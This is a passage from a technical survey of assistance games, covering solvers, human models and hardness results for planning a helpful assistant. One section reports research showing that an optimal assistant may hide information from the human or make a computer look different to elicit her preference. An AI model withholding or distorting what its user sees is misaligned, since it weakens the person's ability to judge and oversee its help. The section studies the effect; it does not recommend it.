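Malik and colleagues tested the update on kitchens with different numbers of recipes and ingredients. The table gives their running times for exact solutions with two ingredients, where each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Time with the standard update | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
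| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard solver, which ran out of memory (16 GB) when there were more. Both methods scaled worse with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes, as expected from the number of follow-up plans. With three ingredients, the modified solver took five seconds, while the standard one did not finish within two hours.

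Larger kitchens need approximate solvers, which can use the same update. One such solver is point-based value iteration, which performs backups only for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour on kitchens with five ingredients, the standard version found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. With four recipes, it reached only about three quarters of that maximum and the standard version half.

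The other approximate solver, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many plays of the game. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the game within 30,000 simulations. With four recipes and four ingredients, it averaged 0.631, against 0.429 for standard POMCP and 0.511 for a variant built for teams, though the ranges overlap across runs. In another game, a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover towards rocks whose value only the scientist knows. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, the other two methods ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified method found the optimal policy for two steps each in under two hours.

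One of the kitchens they solved had about $10^{10}$ states, but the number of goals stayed small. Laidlaw and colleagues place this work among several small-scale studies with around ten goals or fewer.

### Teaching as part of the solution

The human teaches because the maximum in the update compares her actions by what the assistant will do after each one; the update has no separate rule for teaching. This is why she signals a sandwich by doing nothing in the two-recipe kitchen, although that kitchen doesn't require teaching. Stronger evidence comes from kitchens with more recipes, where Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a pair in which the human acts as if alone and the assistant responds optimally to her. The optimal pair always made the right meal, while the other pair failed up to half the time.

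They then simulated humans who made mistakes, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. Averaged over assistants trained on four models of the human, the players made the right meal 94% of the time when the human taught perfectly and 91% when she taught with Boltzmann noise. When the human acted as if she were alone, the rates were 70% without noise and 41% with it.

A pilot study with 12 people tested whether people behave this way. Each participant had two turns to make an assigned recipe with a virtual robot. The researchers picked the recipe at random from a set of two to five, and the robot did not know which one it was. One robot expected teaching and the other did not, and participants knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better with five recipes but no better with two, three or four, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant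 ($p = 0.08$). Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but what they knew about the robots may have influenced them, and ten participants had a technical background. Many said they played much the same way with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach without working out what the robot expects, at least in a two-turn game.

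Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had described this kind of solution a year earlier, borrowing from psychologists' models of teachers and learners. A pedagogic human picks her actions partly to inform the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant interprets them as chosen for that purpose. This threatens to become an endless regress, because she must predict how it will interpret her, and its interpretation depends on her prediction. The paper avoids the regress by looking for a fixed point, at which her choices and its interpretation agree:

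$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The first formula gives the human's policy, and the second gives the assistant's new belief $b'$ after it sees her action. The two depend on each other because $Q$ includes the value of continuing from $b'$. Fisac and colleagues worked backwards from the last turn, solving for this fixed point at each step over a grid of possible beliefs. They assumed that the human can estimate the assistant's belief and sees the assistant's action before choosing her own. The 2018 update avoids this circular dependence because a conditional plan directly specifies the assistant's response to each human action, and the solver uses the belief only to choose among finished plans.

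Their example is another kitchen, in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A human trying to teach the robot that she wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A robot that assumes expert demonstration (behaviour that is optimal for the task in isolation) does not infer this from the same actions. With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for a pair relying on expert demonstration. With a perfectly rational human, the rates were 100% and 71%. With a very noisy human ($\beta = 1$), both pairs did badly, at 29% and 24%.

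A game can have several such fixed points. If the human has a blue button and a red one, pressing blue could mean "bring the blue object" or "bring the red object", as long as both players interpret it the same way. A planner that computes both policies can pick either convention. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever convention seems most natural, but their equations don't determine which one that is.

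### Games that one action can settle

The modified update still requires planning over many turns of uncertainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead looked for games in which the assistant can learn everything it needs to know from the human's first action.

In their example, a human and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. One block is on the ground with another on top of it. If the human wants a low shape, both remaining blocks go at the side. If she wants a tall L, one goes at the side and the other on top. She places a block, then the robot sees it and places the last one. The two earn 1 for each block that fits her goal and lose 1 for each that does not.

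The method imagines a chain of players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- H0 is a human who works towards her goal as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that takes the human for H0, updates its belief accordingly and chooses its response with some noise.
- H2 is a human who expects to be working with R1 and picks her action with its response in mind.
- R3 is a robot that takes the human for H2. This is the one that acts in the real world.

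Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief that the human wants the low shape. If she does, H0 has to place her block at the side. If she wants the L, H0 can start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape becomes

$$\frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.30$ this is only 0.46. R1 still considers the L more likely, so it completes the L by placing the last block on top. If the human starts with a block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the L and adds the side block, so she gets the wrong shape either way. The same happens whenever $b$ is below one third. The human's rationality makes no difference, because the formula already assumes that H0 never errs. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a thesis on the same method, calls this limit a hard bound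 on what the robot can infer.

To see how R3 escapes the limit, consider what H2 expects from each action when $b = 0.30$ and R1's own Boltzmann parameter is 1. With a belief of 0.46, R1 places its block at the side 46% of the time. After a block on top, it does so 88% of the time. Her expected rewards are:

| Human places her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
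| at the side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

So H2 places her block at the side if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the L. R3 knows this, so when it sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that she wants the low shape and places the last block at the side as well. Both goals now earn the full reward of 2. But a human who wants the L and isn't trying to signal may start at the side, and R3 will then build the low shape.

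The human's signaling depends on R1's noise. If R1 always took the action it estimated to be best, it would complete the L whatever she did, so her two actions would be equally good and she would have no reason to prefer either as a signal. With even a little noise, she does slightly better by taking a different action for each goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution in every "action-separable" game. A game qualifies if it meets two conditions as the players' noise shrinks towards zero. First, H2's best actions for different goals must not overlap. Second, after any of these actions, the two players must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. R3 then learns the goal from the first action and plays as a fully informed robot would, so the pair earns as much as a fully informed team, which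 is the most any pair of policies can earn. Since the players share one reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

Their algorithm checks both conditions and returns the signal for each goal in time proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^H| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^R|$. It still needs the values that a fully informed team could achieve, but these come from an ordinary MDP. The conditions exclude the large kitchen, because a human with four actions cannot have a separate signal for each of ten recipes. They also exclude any game in which the human can signal only by wasting a turn. The method therefore applies only to games without the shortage of signals that makes one-round games NP-hard. The paper leaves to future work games in which one action fits several goals.

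The tests calculate the robot's belief in the block-building game and involve no human participants. As the human becomes more rational, R1's belief levels off at $2b/(1+b)$, while R3's keeps rising towards 1. How quickly R3's belief rises depends heavily on the prior. With $b = 0.30$ and R1's parameter at 1, the paper's formulas give R3 a belief of 0.93 in the low shape if the human's $\beta$ is 5. With $b = 0.01$, her $\beta$ has to reach about 270 before R3's belief passes one half, because at that prior a human who wants the L has almost no reason to prefer one action to the other. The paper's claim that a human can correct the robot from any starting belief is true of a perfectly rational human, but a real person might fail to correct a robot that starts confident and wrong.

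### When the human cannot see everything

All of these methods assume that the human can see the whole state of the world. If she can't, the modified update no longer works, because it picks her best action separately for each situation, and she has to take the same action in situations she cannot tell apart. She then needs her own belief about the state, so finding her best response to any fixed assistant plan means solving a POMDP instead of comparing a few numbers.

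If the assistant also has information that the human lacks, its actions can depend on things she has not seen, and each player's policy must cover everything that player might have observed. This makes even a one-turn game with simultaneous moves harder to solve. When only the human has private information, the planner can quickly solve such a game by trying each of the assistant's actions and choosing her best action for each goal. When both have private information, finding the best joint policy is NP-hard, as *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows using a result from the 1980s. Over many turns, the game is as hard as a general Dec-POMDP, so solving it is NEXP-hard.

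Partial observability also changes how a good assistant behaves. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever keep information from her. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but tell her more about the state.

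If an assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it does not interfere. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, for a return of 0. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on first, which shows her whether the installation failed. She then runs the experiment only if the installation worked, for an expected return of 0.5.

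The result changes when the assistant knows something the human does not. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones will work with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, its optimal policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whatever she picks will work. Each deletion is an interfering action because it removes information from the list. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because every version still on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant may have to take interfering actions, but that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. The assistant does not need interfering actions if it has a free and unlimited channel to the human.

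An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors, and will later need the assistant to choose between a processor-based machine and a graphics-based one. If she picks the computer she likes better, the assistant learns nothing about the later choice. The assistant can learn her preference by making one computer look like a graphics-based machine. She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, but only if both players agreed on the code beforehand. Letting the assistant send messages does not solve the problem, because she has the information the assistant lacks. If both can communicate freely, the assistant no longer has an incentive to interfere.

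Human error gives an assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a command has two flags. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the human does not know which flag is better. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better flag, which then has an expected value of 4. A Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because with the manual she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1. The feature of the Boltzmann model that causes this also undermines the optimality proof for noisy humans. Real people may not err in this pattern, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

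They did simulate the trade-off, in a game where a human chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, one that she can see and one that only the assistant might see. The assistant can hide products from her before she chooses. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. With a more reliable human, the assistant could still convey its knowledge by hiding a poor product, but hiding too many kept her from using her own. An assistant with no private information did worse with every product it hid, and the more an assistant could see, the more it gained from hiding products.

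Communication would also help with the computation. Emmons and colleagues point out that if the players share all their private information, the game becomes a POMDP, which is probably easier to solve. Sharing all of it would require the human to state her goal, which people find hard. If the players shared only what they observe of the world, her goal would again be her only private information, and for any given belief about the world, a planner could again choose her action separately for each goal. But messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

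## Holding the human's behaviour fixed and planning the assistant's

The methods described so far compute a policy for both the assistant and the human, but a designer can program only the assistant, and the human's policy is of little use if real people don't follow it. The most common simplification is to assume in advance how the human behaves, treat her as part of the environment, and look only for the assistant's best response.

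### The assistance POMDP

Suppose the human follows a known policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state of the world for each goal. Finding the assistant's best response then means solving an assistance POMDP, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The construction goes as follows:

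- A state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, consisting of the state of the world, which the assistant sees, and the goal, which it does not.
- The actions are the assistant's own.
- On each turn, the human acts according to $\pi_H$, the world changes according to $T$, and $\theta$ stays the same.
- The assistant observes the new state of the world and the human's latest action.
- The reward is the reward of the original game, averaged over what the human might do.

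The transitions and observations fit into one formula, the probability that the human takes action $a^H$ and the world moves to $s'$:

$$\Pr(s', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

In the two-recipe kitchen, suppose the human picks her first ingredient as if she were cooking alone while the assistant adds meat. If she wants a sandwich, the counter will hold either bread and meat or two units of meat, each with probability 1/2. If she wants soup, it will hold bread and meat, two units of meat, or tomatoes and meat, each with probability 1/3. If the two recipes are equally likely, the assistant should expect her to take bread with probability 5/12, meat with probability 5/12 and tomatoes with probability 1/6.

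When the assistant sees her action, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

$T$ drops out because the world responds to an action in the same way whatever the goal. Fern and colleagues point out that if the assistant can see only how the world changed, it has to add up the probabilities of all the human actions that could have caused the change, which brings $T$ back in. When $\pi_H$ describes an expert working alone, the update is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe many such algorithms as the state-estimation half of a best response.

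Fixing $\pi_H$ removes the search over human strategies, so the planner chooses only among the assistant's own actions. Malik and colleagues' modified update also removes this search, but only for a human who sees everything and responds to the assistant's plan in a specified way. An assistance POMDP can model a careless or stubborn human, as long as someone can specify the probabilities of that human's actions. The human and assistant also don't have to agree on a code, because $\pi_H$ already determines what each human action indicates about the goal.

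The assistant must still plan over beliefs, weighing what it might learn against what it could do now. This problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, as the example of the coin-tossing human showed.

### What a fixed human cannot do

The simplification also reduces the reward. Under the 2016 paper's corollary, the human's policy in an optimal pair can depend on the assistant's belief, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write her optimal strategy as $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$, where $b$ is that belief. If her policy depends only on $s$ and $\theta$, she teaches the same way whether or not the assistant has understood her.

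For example, suppose the human is equally likely to want either of two meals and has just glanced at the recipe card for one of them. She glances at the card for the meal she wants 95% of the time, so the assistant is now 95% sure that she wants the meal on that card. The glance changes nothing in the kitchen, so the state is the same whichever card she looked at. She can let the assistant start cooking or first point to the right card. Pointing removes all doubt but takes a turn, which lowers the return for the right meal from 1 to 0.9.

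A human who keeps track of the assistant's belief points only if she glanced at the wrong card. An assistant that knows this can treat her silence as confirmation, so they always make the right meal, for an expected return of $0.95(1) + 0.05(0.9) = 0.995$. A human whose policy depends only on the state and the goal must act the same way after either glance. If she never points, the expected return is 0.95, and if she always points, it is 0.9. If she points for one meal and not the other, she saves the turn in some cases and wastes it in others, and the average is again 0.95, which is the best any fixed policy of this kind can do.

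A planner can recover some of this loss by giving the human a memory. Fern and colleagues note that they don't need to assume a memoryless human, since one can always add the history of play to the state. The planner could also fix a rule for how the human estimates the assistant's belief and add her estimate to the state, as with H2, the imagined human who expects to be working with a naive robot. Either change makes the state space larger, and the human still responds to the assistant that the designer imagined for her. If the designer builds a different assistant, the modelled human's policy stays the same, though a real person might adapt.

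### Help that the human can ignore

The hardness proof for hidden goals relied on a human whose actions revealed nothing about her goal until it was too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli looked for a model that excludes such behaviour but still covers many useful assistants. In their helper-action MDP, the human is competent on her own, recognises good help, and is not harmed by bad help.

Their standard example is a doorman. A person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, such as wood or gold, and must open a door each time she moves to another room. Before each of her moves, the assistant opens one door. If that door lies on a route she considers good, she walks through it and saves herself the effort of opening one. Otherwise she opens another door, as she would have without an assistant.

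In general, each human action $a$ has a matching helper action. If the assistant takes the helper action and $a$ is acceptable to the human, given her goal, she takes $a$ and the pair earns 1. Otherwise, she takes a different action that is acceptable, and the pair earns nothing on that turn. An assistant that knew the goal would always choose a helper action that matched an acceptable human action, so it would earn $m$ over $m$ turns. Regret relative to that assistant is the number of turns on which the human does not take the matching action.

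Fern and Tadepalli's assistant uses a myopic rule, meaning that it never plans beyond the current turn. It keeps a list $C$ of the goals that are consistent with everything the human has done. On each turn it offers the help that would be acceptable for the largest share of those goals, weighted by their prior probabilities:

$$\hat{\pi}(s, C) = \arg\max_a P_0\big(C \cap G(s, a)\big)$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the set of goals for which $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. The rule is cruder than Bayesian updating because it removes goals that become impossible but does not adjust the odds among the rest.

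The assistant's expected regret is still at most the entropy of the prior, because each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose 16 goals are equally likely and the assistant's offer suits 10 of them. If the human rejects it, her goal must be among the other 6. Now suppose the best available offer suits only 6. If she rejects it and does something else, her goal must be one that her own action suits. That action can suit at most 6 goals, because otherwise the assistant would have offered help with it, so again at most 6 remain.

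After $n$ rejections, the goals still on the list therefore have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Her true goal $\theta$ never leaves the list, so $P_0(\theta) \le 2^{-n}$, which means that $n \le -\log_2 P_0(\theta)$. Averaging over goals gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejected offers}] \le -\sum_\theta P_0(\theta) \log_2 P_0(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits. With 16 equally likely goals, the entropy is 4 bits, so the assistant misses at most four times, however long the episode lasts. If one goal has probability 0.85 and the other 15 have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 1.2 bits. The assistant then misses at most 1.2 times on average, although a human with one of the rare goals might reject as many as six offers. A designer who doesn't know the prior can treat all goals as equally likely, which limits the misses to $\log_2 |\Theta|$ in every episode.

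No assistant could do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a branching path with a goal at the end of each branch. With 16 goals, the human passes four forks and is equally likely to turn left or right at each one. Any assistant therefore guesses wrong half the time, or twice on average. The best possible guarantee for an arbitrary game thus lies between half the entropy bound and the full bound, but the papers leave open exactly where.

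Computing the optimal policy remains PSPACE-complete if the world changes at random, but some restricted versions are easier. The difficulty depends on how many actions the human finds acceptable for a given state and goal.

| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | random | fewest misses on average | PSPACE-complete |
| up to a fixed number $k$ | deterministic | fewest misses in the worst case | NP-complete |
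| up to a fixed number $k$ | deterministic | fewest misses on average | NP-hard |
| at most one | deterministic | fewest misses in the worst case | polynomial time |
| at most one | random or deterministic | fewest misses on average | the myopic rule is optimal |

In the doorman game $k$ is 2, since at most two doors lead along a shortest route. For the polynomial case, the planner draws a tree of the human's path to each goal and numbers it from the ends back to the start. Each end gets 0. Each fork gets the highest number among its branches, plus one if two or more branches tie for that number. The number at the start is the smallest worst-case count of misses. It is 4 for the path with four forks and 16 goals, but 1 if the 16 goals lie along one corridor, with a single goal branching off at each junction. In the corridor, the assistant always offers help straight ahead, so it misses only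 once, when the human turns off and reveals her goal.

The assumption that help never hurts is a strong one. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example in which good advice leaves a person worse off. She can go left for a sure reward of 0.5, or go right to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right gains 1. Left to herself, she goes left and gets 0.5. If she ever reached the second choice, she would pick at random. The assistant recommends the optimal route, right and then right again, and she accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$. Her expected return is

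$$(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha^2$$

If $\alpha = 0.25$, this is about 0.44, which is less than she gets alone. The advice helps only if $\alpha$ is above one half, because the assistant leads her to a place where she needs help, and she may then refuse it. Helper-action MDPs rule this out, since a human who considers only left acceptable would reject the advice to go right.

Dieckow and Murena fix the human's behaviour more realistically by building her acceptance rate and her own habits into the transition probabilities. If the planner knows both, she is never worse off with the assistance than without it. They tested this on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid while certain landmarks attracted or repelled them. Planning around the users' behaviour gave higher and steadier returns than recommending the best route, especially when users rarely accepted suggestions. When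 acceptance decayed over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. It did worst when it greatly overestimated users' willingness to follow advice.

### Choosing an approximate planner

Most assistants do not fit the helper-action model, so the entropy bound does not apply to them. In Fern and colleagues' larger cooking game, for instance, the human cannot ignore what the assistant does to the food. Fern and colleagues wanted a planner that could respond within seconds while its model of the human kept changing, and they judged general POMDP solvers too slow. Their assistant updates its belief after each human action and then chooses its own action with a heuristic.

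The heuristic they used most is QMDP. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, so the planner solves one such MDP for each goal. This gives $Q_\theta(s, a^R)$, the return from taking action $a^R$ now and then helping optimally with goal $\theta$. QMDP averages these values over the assistant's belief and takes the action with the highest average:

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(s, b, a^R) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R)$$

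An assistant using QMDP can be useful before it knows the goal. In the two-recipe kitchen, it adds meat at once if the human is going to add something else, since both recipes need meat. Unlike the myopic rule, QMDP uses the full belief and accounts for how much each outcome is worth. But every $Q_\theta$ is calculated as if the assistant will know the goal from the next turn on, whatever it does this turn, so QMDP assigns no value to gathering information.

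Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and does nothing but answer questions. The assistant can make either drink, ask which one she wants, or wait. Making the right drink gives a reward of 1, making the wrong one gives 0, and either ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and asking reduces the reward by 0.05 because it interrupts her. Asking and then making the right drink is worth $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$, and guessing is worth 0.5. QMDP also gives asking a value of 0.85, but it gives waiting a value of 0.9, because it assumes that the assistant will know which drink she wants on the next turn whether or not it asks. So the assistant waits. Waiting doesn't change its belief, so it waits again on every later turn, and she never gets a drink.

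Looking a little further ahead fixes this. A planner can simulate one turn, update the belief according to what the assistant would observe, and only then apply QMDP:

| Method | Wait | Ask | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| One turn of look-ahead, then QMDP | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Exact value | 0.765 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

With one turn of look-ahead, the planner accounts for the fact that waiting would leave the belief at even odds, so it asks. With a larger penalty for asking, such as 0.12, the planner needs more look-ahead. Asking would then be worth 0.78, and the planner would still wait with one turn of look-ahead. It would ask only with two, because the value of waiting then falls to 0.729.

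QMDP would be exact if the human always revealed her goal at the end of the current turn. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a related case, in which the human says nothing until some later time and then states her whole reward function at once. The best policy balances the reward the assistant expects in the meantime against its ability to pursue whatever goal she might announce. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extended QMDP to two players for their block-building robot. They call it optimistic in general, and prove it exact only for games in which the human's first action can reveal her goal.

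Fern and colleagues expected QMDP to work well because people usually move towards what they want, so an assistant that does nothing will often learn the goal within a few turns. After that, QMDP's assumption is not far wrong. When the belief is very uncertain, QMDP often prefers to do nothing, which at least gives the human time to reveal more. This is harmless in a kitchen where the human is already cooking, but it fails when she is waiting for the assistant to speak. None of their experiments included questions, though they thought a little look-ahead would be enough to handle them.

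They look ahead using sparse sampling. For each assistant action, the planner draws a few possible goals from the belief, simulates how a human with each goal would respond, and repeats this from each resulting situation until it reaches a set depth, where it applies the heuristic. The answer approaches the exact one as the depth and the number of samples grow, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with depth. With five actions and two samples per action, each extra turn multiplies the number of situations by ten.

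POMCP, the simulation method that Malik and colleagues adapted, also samples goals from the belief, but it runs more of its simulations on actions that have done well so far, so it can look further ahead along promising sequences of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar tree search in AssistanceZero, for a game with too many goals to solve an MDP for each one.

The choice of method depends mainly on how the assistant will learn the goal. If it only offers help that people can freely ignore, the myopic rule takes little computation and comes with a guarantee. If its actions have lasting effects but the human's behaviour soon reveals her goal, QMDP is a reasonable choice, provided there are few enough goals to solve an MDP for each. If the assistant must ask, test or wait strategically, it needs some form of tree search, which takes more computation.

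### Tests with people and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their heuristics on 12 computer science graduate students, in the doorman game and in a kitchen with eight recipes. They compared two ways of estimating $Q_\theta$. The first solved the MDPs using a standard model of a nearly rational human. The second, called rollout, simulated a single assistant action and then let the simulated human finish the task alone. The table compares the number of actions the participants took with the fewest they would have needed without help.

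| Game | Method | Fewest actions without help | Actions with the assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | solved MDPs | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doorman | rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | solved MDPs | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

These figures probably understate the savings, because they are measured against a perfect player and the students sometimes took roundabout routes. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not save everything, because the person always opens the first door herself. The heuristics achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over random help. In the kitchen, rollout did better because it acted sooner, while the other method tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe.

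To test whether looking ahead would help, Fern and colleagues replaced the students with simulated users that behaved as the students had. In the doorman game, sparse sampling to a depth of three raised the average saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game it made no significant difference. The comparison favoured sparse sampling, because the planner had an exact model of the simulated users, which it would not have of real people. Planning to learn the human's goal therefore had little benefit in these games, as one would expect when the human's own movements reveal it.

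Their other test used records of someone opening or saving a file 810 times in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant recommended three folders at a time, one of which opened immediately, so there were about 5.6 million possible recommendations. An existing tool made one recommendation per request and considered only folders the person had used before and the folders containing them. It required an average of 1.37 clicks, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. Fern and colleagues' assistant revised its recommendations after every click and considered all the folders, which reduced the average by about 10%, to 1.23. The user in this test was also simulated, and always accepted a recommendation that shortened her path.

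## Choosing a model of the human, and what a wrong one costs

Every assistant that plans against a fixed human relies on a human model, the rule $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The obliging simulated user in the folder test is one example. The assistant uses the model both to predict the human's actions and to infer her goal, so a wrong model may lead it to plan for events that never happen, or to become confident of a goal she doesn't have.

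### The models and what they assume

Many human models are versions of one formula, which De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, use to simulate people who receive advice:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}$$

Here $Q$ is the return the human can expect from an action, $p$ describes her habits, and $\beta$ measures how strongly her goal affects her choice.

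| Human model | $p$ | $\beta$ | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | equal for all actions | infinite | she never makes a mistake |
| Noisily optimal (Boltzmann) | equal for all actions | positive | her mistakes are random, and rarer when they cost more |
| Imitation | learned from records | 0 | she will act as the people in the records did |
| Imitation with planning | learned from records | positive | she has habits, but departs from them when her goal gives her enough reason |

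Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and opens one of two tins. The right tin is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. A Boltzmann human with $\beta = 1$ opens the right tin 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 5$ does so 99.3% of the time. An assistant that starts out thinking tea and coffee equally likely and sees her open the tea tin will therefore be 73% or 99.3% sure that she wants tea, depending on which $\beta$ its designer chose.

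Now suppose she wants tea, but someone has swapped the tins, and she opens the coffee tin three times by mistake. The assistant's belief that she wants tea falls to 5% with $\beta = 1$, and to about one in 3.3 million with $\beta = 5$. The Boltzmann model treats the three mistakes as independent accidents, although they have a common cause. A designer who knew about her habit could set $p$ to 90% for the tin in the familiar place, and with $\beta = 1$ the belief would fall only to 34%.

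The Boltzmann formula's predictions also depend on how the designer counts actions. If the cupboard holds two identical tea tins and the model lists them separately, the predicted chance that the same person with $\beta = 1$ goes for tea rises from 73% to 84%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in their block-building game by treating equivalent placements as one action.

Imitation avoids assumptions about rationality, but it needs records of similar situations, and people may behave differently once an assistant is present. Inferring goals also requires records labelled with what each person wanted, so that $p$ can depend on $\theta$. Adding planning helps in situations that the records don't cover, because $Q$ is still higher for sensible actions there. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in Minecraft, including some of these.

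A designer can also give a language model a goal and a description of the person, and have it play the user. This requires no $Q$-values and suits tasks in which the human acts by writing. The designer assumes that the model writes what a real user with that goal would write. Inferring the goal also requires estimating how probable the user's actual message was under each possible goal, which is harder than producing a plausible message.

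People who receive advice need a further rule for when they accept it. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the person first thinks of an action $a$ herself and then switches to the assistant's suggestion $a'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta_2\,[Q(a') - Q(a)]\big)}$$

These $Q$-values can come from a mistaken understanding of the task. Suppose $\beta_2 = 5$, her idea is worth 0.5 and the suggestion is worth 0.8. She accepts 82% of the time if she knows both values, but only 38% of the time if she thinks the suggestion is worth 0.4. An assistant that ignores her misunderstanding will treat a refusal as evidence that she wants something else. De Peuter and Kaski therefore have the assistant infer her biases along with her goal. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, this worked better than ignoring her biases.

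### Why data cannot settle the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no number of observations is enough to learn a person's goals and biases together without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. (This $p$ is unrelated to the habits above.) A pair $(p, R)$ fits her behaviour if $p(R)$ is the policy she follows.

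Take a person who makes soup every evening, and suppose the assistant knows exactly what she does in every situation. All of these explanations fit equally well:

- She wants soup and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she happens to take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
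- She hates soup and plans as badly as possible, so that she always ends up with what she hates.

More observations cannot help, because every explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation. By contrast, much of the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning disappears if one can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

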